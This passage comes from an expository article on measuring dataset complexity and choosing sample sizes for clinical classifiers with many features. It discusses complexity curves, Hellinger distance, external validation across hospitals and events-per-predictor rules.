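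| Polygons with four or seven corners | 2,000 | well sampled |
| Protein families | 271 to 1,051 | some classes undersampled |
| Light spectra of mouth tissue | 132 diseased, 856 healthy | diseased class irregular because of outliers |

The heart data have only 13 features for 303 patients, so their T2 of about 0.04 suggests a dense sample. But the component criterion behaved as it did on high-dimensional Gaussian data, which it did on none of the other five sets. The measurements include age, chest pain type and exercise test results, and their values evidently occur in so many combinations that few patients have a close match.

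Duin and Pękalska trained two linear classifiers on the distances and compared them with nearest-neighbour rules. The linear classifiers generally did better, but on the heart data a rule that takes a vote among several neighbours beat both.

Squaring all the distances in a data set emphasises large differences and makes the data simpler by the study's criteria, while taking square roots brings out fine detail and makes the data more complex. On the polygons and the ten digits, a simpler version gave lower errors with small training sets, and a more detailed version did so with large ones. A researcher with few examples may therefore do better with a cruder description of them.

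Duin and Pękalska consider a well-sampled problem simpler and an undersampled one more complex. This doesn't contradict the warning by Lorena and colleagues that sparse data look simpler than they are, because the two are measuring different things. A hyperplane separates a sparse sample easily, so L2 is low. Duin and Pękalska ask whether the sample is large enough to describe the classes, and a sparse one isn't. In their view, a problem has no complexity until somebody has chosen how to represent it and collected examples, so there is no true complexity behind the data. For the study with 50 patients and 1,000 features, their answer is the safer guide because it leads the researcher to distrust the perfect separation.

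If a dataset meets these criteria, further examples from the same source would probably resemble the ones already collected. This doesn't show that the classes differ, because the criteria are applied to one class at a time. A classifier may still succeed on a dataset that fails them, since a simple boundary between classes can be learned from sparse samples.

Repeated measurements can make a dataset pass the test when it shouldn't. If 50 patients make 20 recordings each, every recording has 19 others close to it, so the sample looks dense even though it contains only 50 voices. The mouth-tissue data may have this problem, since the 988 spectra came from 234 people.

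### The complexity curve

In *Complexity curve*, Zubek and Plewczynski (2016) draw random subsets of a given size, usually 20, and measure how far the distribution of the features in each subset is from the distribution in the full set. They plot the average distance against the size of the subset. If the curve drops quickly, a small part of the data is enough to represent the rest. The area under the curve summarises it as a number between 0 and 1, where a high value means sparse data.

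Their measure of difference between two distributions p and q is the squared Hellinger distance,

H² = ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Nobody can estimate a joint distribution of many features from a small sample, so Zubek and Plewczynski treat the features as independent. They compute H² for each feature separately and combine the results:

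H² = 1 − (1 − H₁²)(1 − H₂²) … (1 − H_d²).

They first transform the data to remove correlations, which makes the assumption less wrong but doesn't remove every kind of dependence.

On 81 data sets, the area under the curve correlated more strongly with the logarithm of T2 than with any of Ho and Basu's other measures. This is expected because both depend on the amount of data relative to the number of features. The area also depends on how each feature's values are distributed. The area's correlations with classifier performance were weak, at most about 0.22 in size, and mostly not significant.

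The curve is useful for large data sets. Zubek and Plewczynski used it to decide how many examples to keep in three of them. They kept between 4 and 33 per cent, and the classifiers lost almost no accuracy.

This measure works badly when features far outnumber examples. If each feature differs by an H² of only 0.01, the formula gives 0.10 for ten features but more than 0.9999 for 1,000, because many small differences add up to nearly the maximum. For seven sets of gene measurements, the areas were all between 0.958 and 0.983, but logistic regression ranked the cases perfectly in the leukaemia and lymphoma sets and had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, in the prostate set. The prostate set had the smallest area, so by this measure it should have been the easiest.

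On a chessboard, the complexity curve errs in the opposite direction and understates the difficulty. Black and white squares have the same distribution of row numbers and the same distribution of column numbers. The colour depends on the combination of row and column, which the curve ignores because it assumes that features are independent. When Zubek and Plewczynski went from a two-dimensional to a three-dimensional chessboard, the problem became much harder for a decision tree, but the complexity curve hardly changed.

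The curve also always ends at zero, because the last subset is the whole data set. So the curve can't show whether the data set represents patients outside it.

### Data from elsewhere

Shuffles, learning curves and complexity curves use only patients already in the study, so, like cross-validation, they can't detect errors on a group the study didn't recruit. Suppose such a group makes up a tenth of the patients at another hospital. A test set of 50 patients from there will include five members of the group on average, and has a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one.

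Testing on data from a new hospital can also expose a misleading property shared by all the original data. Wadduwage and colleagues cite pneumonia detectors that did well on X-rays from the hospital where they were trained but worse on those from other hospitals. The detectors had learned to recognise the hospital's images instead of signs of disease.

A small external test can easily miss such a failure. If five of the 50 test patients come from the new group and the classifier misdiagnoses all of them, its error rate rises by at most 10 percentage points, while the standard error of a score on 50 patients is about 6. Examining the new group separately helps, but five patients give only a rough estimate. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives an example in which a standard method requires 1,056 patients and a Bayesian one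 requires 1,181. Under both methods, the most patients are needed to estimate the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme.

A classifier's success at a second hospital is reassuring only if that hospital differs from the first in ways that could make the classifier fail. If both hospitals exclude patients with a second illness, the test doesn't show how the classifier performs on those patients. If both use a portable X-ray machine for their sickest patients, a classifier that has learned to recognise the machine will pass at both.

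### How many examples to collect

An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten *events* per predictor, where an event is a patient with the outcome in question. For 1,000 features and two equally common classes, this means 20,000 patients. That happens to be about the number at which logistic regression without regularisation first has a finite solution in version B, but the nearest-mean classifier needs only about 520 patients for an error of 5 per cent, so no single number of patients per feature can suit both methods.

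Counting only the final features can make a sample look large enough, as with the radiomics studies mentioned at the start. *Development and internal validation of a radiomics-clinical combined model* describes a model that predicts from scans whether breast cancer has disappeared from the lymph nodes after chemotherapy. The study had 118 events and the model had 5 final predictors, which gives 23.6 events per predictor. Counting the 18 candidates in the last selection step instead gives 6.6.

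Newer methods for choosing a sample size use formulas or simulations. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) applied several of them to the same three cases. For a case with only 10 predictors, the recommendations for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients. Even two simulation programs with the same target gave 940 and 3,510. More flexible machine-learning methods needed five to ten times as many patients on average.

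The methods disagree partly because they guarantee different things. Many ensure only that models reach the target performance on average. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that performance can vary so much between samples that a particular study may still have a poor chance of getting close to the target. Shamsutdinova and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sample size at which 80 per cent of simulated studies reach the target.

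There is still no standard way to calculate how many examples a study with thousands of features needs. Shamsutdinova and colleagues say that the existing formulas don't extend easily to such data, and Zhong and colleagues found no widely adopted method in radiomics. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer detection from blood and other body fluids, explains that the number depends on how strong the signal is, how many features carry it, and how the researcher selects features and regularises the classifier.

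Simulation can take all this into account, but whoever runs it has to supply the strength of the signal. In version B, where the class centres are 4 units apart, the nearest-mean classifier needs about 175 patients to reach an error of 10 per cent. If the centres are 3 units apart, it needs about 1,200. A pilot study of 50 patients can't reliably distinguish these two cases, because the squared distance is 16 in one and 9 in the other, and the pilot's estimate of it has a standard error of about 4. The laboratory should therefore plan for the weaker signal, or recalculate how many patients it needs as more join.
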